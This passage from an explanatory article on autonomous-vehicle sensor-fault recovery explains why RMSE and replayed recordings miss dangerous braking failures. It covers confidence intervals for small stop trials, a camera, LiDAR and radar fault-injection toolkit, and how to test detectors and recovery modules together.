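|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m too short | 2 m | 2 m | none | 0 s | Stops 7 m before the obstacle |
| Always 2 m too long | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 0 s | Stops 3 m before it |
| Every hundredth reading 20 m too long | 2 m | 0.2 m | 20 m | 0.1 s | Stops 3 m before it |
| Ten readings in a row, out of 1,000, 20 m too long | 2 m | 0.2 m | 20 m | 1 s | Hits it at 39 km/h |

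All four recovery modules have an RMSE of 2 metres. The last two are exact 99% of the time, so they have the lowest MAE, but one of them causes the crash because its bad readings come in a row. A single bad reading delays braking by a tenth of a second, so ten in a row delay it by a second, and the car then has only 35 metres left.

If a module outputs a range instead of a single value, researchers can measure its *interval coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the range. A 90% range should contain the true value 90% of the time. A module can achieve this with uselessly wide ranges, so the average width matters too.

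Overall coverage can also be high even when the ranges fail in emergencies. If 5% of readings come from emergencies, and the range contains the true value for 95% of the other readings but for none of the emergency ones, overall coverage is still about 90%. Tsai and colleagues published no coverage figures for their forecasts.

### Scoring direction, worst case and braking

A better set of scores would first separate overestimates from underestimates. The dangerous errors are overestimating the gap to an obstacle and underestimating the car's own speed, which makes the controller brake too little.

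Describing the worst case takes two numbers, the largest error in the dangerous direction and the longest time the error stays above what the controller can tolerate. Choi and colleagues published a criterion of this kind for drones and rovers, an error of at most 3 metres for 10 seconds. In their later comparison of virtual sensors, Brandt and colleagues also recorded the weakest fault that made each estimate worthless.

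To show the effect on braking, Tsai and colleagues reported the share of successful stops and the braking delay, measured from the first valid signal to stop. The delay doesn't cover failed stops, but reporting the speed at which the car reaches the obstacle would. In the example above, this speed is zero for three of the error patterns and 39 km/h for the fourth. When other traffic is present, researchers can count collisions, as Nascimento and colleagues did in their study of false perceptions.

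These scores depend on the controller and the situation, so a result for one car may not apply to another. MAE and RMSE are still useful for comparing modules on the same recordings, but they do not measure safety.

### Why replaying a recording isn't enough

In an open-loop test, the software processes a recording and its output changes nothing. The recorded car had good sensors and braked on time, so the readings stay the same however bad the replacement values are. The crash in the example shows what this misses:

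| Time after braking should have started | Gap and speed in the recording | Gap and speed if the car brakes one second late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55 m, 20 m/s | 55 m, 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 37 m, 16 m/s | 35 m, 20 m/s |
| 2 s | 23 m, 12 m/s | 17 m, 16 m/s |
| 3 s | 13 m, 8 m/s | 3 m, 12 m/s |

At three seconds, the replay gives the module a 13-metre reading recorded by a car that is about to stop safely. On the road, the module would have to work 3 metres from an obstacle that the car can no longer avoid. The replay can't show whether the module's error grows in such situations. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey of driving systems that use one network from sensors to steering, concludes that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

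*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that closed-loop test results depend on details of the controller and the simulator, and recommends testing on both real recordings and a simulation in which other traffic reacts.

Open-loop scores can still be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The two benchmarks' overall scores ranked the systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). The open-loop collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance. With eight systems, the 95% range for that correlation is roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so there may be no relation.

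Part of the difference comes from slow driving. Systems that gave up progress for safety ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. A recovery module that often makes a car hesitate could likewise look better in a replay than on the road. But these benchmarks compare driving systems, not recovery modules, so the correlations may differ when a module has replaced some of the readings.

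*DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two approaches. Other road users follow recorded paths, while a simulator generates what the test car's sensors would detect from its current position. A wrong replacement value could therefore change the car's path and its later readings. But the other road users don't react to it. If a false activation makes the test car brake suddenly, the recorded car behind may hit it, although a real driver might have stopped.

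### What 30 stops can show

With the distance correction switched on, the QCar 2 stopped successfully in 24 of 30 attempts under attack, or 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

range = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For the complete system's 24 successes in 30 attempts, the range is about 63% to 90%. For the 5 successes in 30 without correction, it is 7% to 34%. The ranges don't overlap, so the complete system almost certainly helped. But 30 attempts are too few to tell whether it fails in one stop out of ten or in more than one out of three.

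The formula assumes that the stops are independent, but the vehicle made two stops per run, and a problem such as a badly adjusted camera could have spoiled both. If both stops in a run always had the same outcome, the 30 stops would be only as informative as 15, and the range would widen to about 55% to 93%.

The result also depends on how long the attacks last. In Tsai and colleagues' tests without correction, a patch lasting 0.5 seconds prevented a successful stop 50% of the time, one lasting 1 second 90% of the time, and one lasting 3 seconds every time.

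All 30 stops without an attack succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. In general, after n attempts without a failure, the true rate could be up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails would therefore take about 3,000 stops without a failure.

Small trials are better at revealing problems. The Lexus's safety driver had to take over from the unprotected network after a few seconds, and that single run was enough to show that the network could fail.

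### A toolkit of camera, LiDAR and radar faults

Different research groups add different faults, which makes their results hard to compare. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a classification of sensor faults by cause, together with free software that adds them to recordings. It has 94 routines:

| Cause | Example | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
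| Environment | Mud on the sensor's window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Embedded software | Lost data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combination | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Faults that vary in severity have four levels, from mild to extreme. The software applies them in bursts of consecutive frames, and it can make gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, worsen over time. For each frame it records the fault, its severity and the random numbers used, so another group can recreate the same damage. The original frame is available as pseudo-ground truth.

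Some routines follow physical formulas. In fog, a LiDAR return from distance r keeps a share of its strength equal to

exp(−2σr), where σ = 3.912 / visibility

At a visibility of 50 metres, σ is 0.078 per metre, and a return from 20 metres away keeps about 4% of its strength. Most of the other settings are rules of thumb that increase with severity. Possenti and colleagues haven't calibrated the severity levels against sensors with real damage, so they advise treating results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to a fault, not as safety figures.

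Their own tests only illustrate the faults. They applied five severe faults to one frame from each type of sensor and showed the results as pictures. For some of the LiDAR and radar faults, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the largest effect. They didn't run a detector or a recovery module on the data, so the work doesn't yet show which faults are most dangerous or which repairs succeed.

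The toolkit would be most useful for extending tests like those of M²-Occ beyond missing images. One routine repeats the last good camera image, and another delays images by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. A module that checks only for black images would detect neither fault. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 24 metres during the longest delay.

The toolkit can't test most of the other cases. It includes no simulated faults for wheel-speed, inertial or satellite sensors, which excludes the Lexus network and the virtual sensors on drones and rovers. Its radar routines work on finished images of distance and direction from a rotating radar, so they can't insert an interference burst into the raw samples, where many radar repairs take place. It also processes each sensor separately, so if a user adds "severe" fog to both camera and LiDAR recordings, the fog may be denser in one than in the other.

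Because the toolkit works on recordings, it can't provide a closed-loop test by itself. Possenti and colleagues list older tools that add faults inside a driving simulator. One of them, CarFASE, has been demonstrated on the driver-assistance software OpenPilot with brightness changes and speckled image noise.

### Faults that were not in the training data

A network trained and tested on the same artificial faults may learn patterns specific to the program that generates them. Brandt and colleagues therefore included in their tests a doubled signal that was absent from the training data. They also repeated the training from ten random starting points. Their method gave consistent results, but those of a network pretrained only on average values varied markedly on unfamiliar faults, so a single training run could have made that network look much better or worse than it usually is.

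A stricter test would leave out one family of faults at a time, train on the rest, and test on the missing family. This is informative only if the families differ enough, and a doubled signal is too similar to an offset to count as a separate family.

The one-class classifier in the cruise-control system trains only on fault-free driving, so every fault in its test is new to it. Unusual driving is also new to it, so tests need to include rare but correct readings. For example, Brandt and colleagues excluded recordings of a spin and an engine problem that could have served as a separate test of how the network handles correct readings that look wrong.

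### What clean data reveal

Faults are much rarer on the road than in tests, so tests make false activations look less important than they are. Suppose one reading in 10,000 on the road is faulty, and a detector flags 99% of faulty readings and 0.1% of correct ones. In a million readings, it flags 99 faulty ones and about 1,000 correct ones, so about ten in eleven activations are false. In a test where half the readings are faulty, only about one in 1,000 of the same detector's activations is false.

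Researchers should run the complete system on long fault-free drives and report how many false activations occur per hour and how large the errors in the replacement values are. The size of the error matters because a false activation that changes the gap by 10 centimetres does little harm, while a change of 10 metres could cause a crash.

Tests on clean data can also show whether an improvement comes from recovery. In the October revision of their paper, Lin and colleagues added M²-Occ to a second occupancy network, TPVFormer. Averaged over the six cases with one missing camera, the pedestrian score rose from 13.6% to 26.2%, whereas with SurroundOcc it had fallen when the rear camera was missing. But TPVFormer's pedestrian score also rose with all six cameras working, from 19.6% to 28.9%, so about three quarters of the gain appeared without any camera failure.

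The rest may be real recovery, since losing a camera lowered the score by 6.0 points without M²-Occ and by 2.7 with it. However, small differences in these scores may be misleading. Without M²-Occ, TPVFormer's score for road surface rose from 15.5% to 19.0% when the back-right camera was lost, even though losing a camera can't add information about the road.

### Testing the detector and the recovery module together

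Separate scores for detection and replacement don't show how well the two work together. Suppose a fault makes the gap 10 metres too long for 2 seconds. The detector takes half a second to respond, and the replacement values are then wrong by 1 metre. Over the whole fault,

RMSE = √(0.25 × 10² + 0.75 × 1²) ≈ 5.1 metres

A test that gives the module the exact start of the fault would show an error of 1 metre. The real error could be even larger than 5.1 metres, because the module may base its first replacement on readings from the half second before the alarm.

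Wang and colleagues scored only detection, and Lin and colleagues scored only the repair. Tsai and colleagues tested both together in their stop-sign trials but couldn't separate their effects.

Three runs with the same faults would separate the causes: one without recovery, one with recovery and the real detector, and one in which the researchers tell the module when the fault starts and ends. The difference between the first two measures the benefit of the whole system, and the difference between the last two measures how much imperfect detection worsens the results. The detector's threshold has to stay the same in the fault-free drives. Otherwise, researchers could combine the high detection rate of a low threshold with the few false activations of a high one, and report results that no car could achieve.
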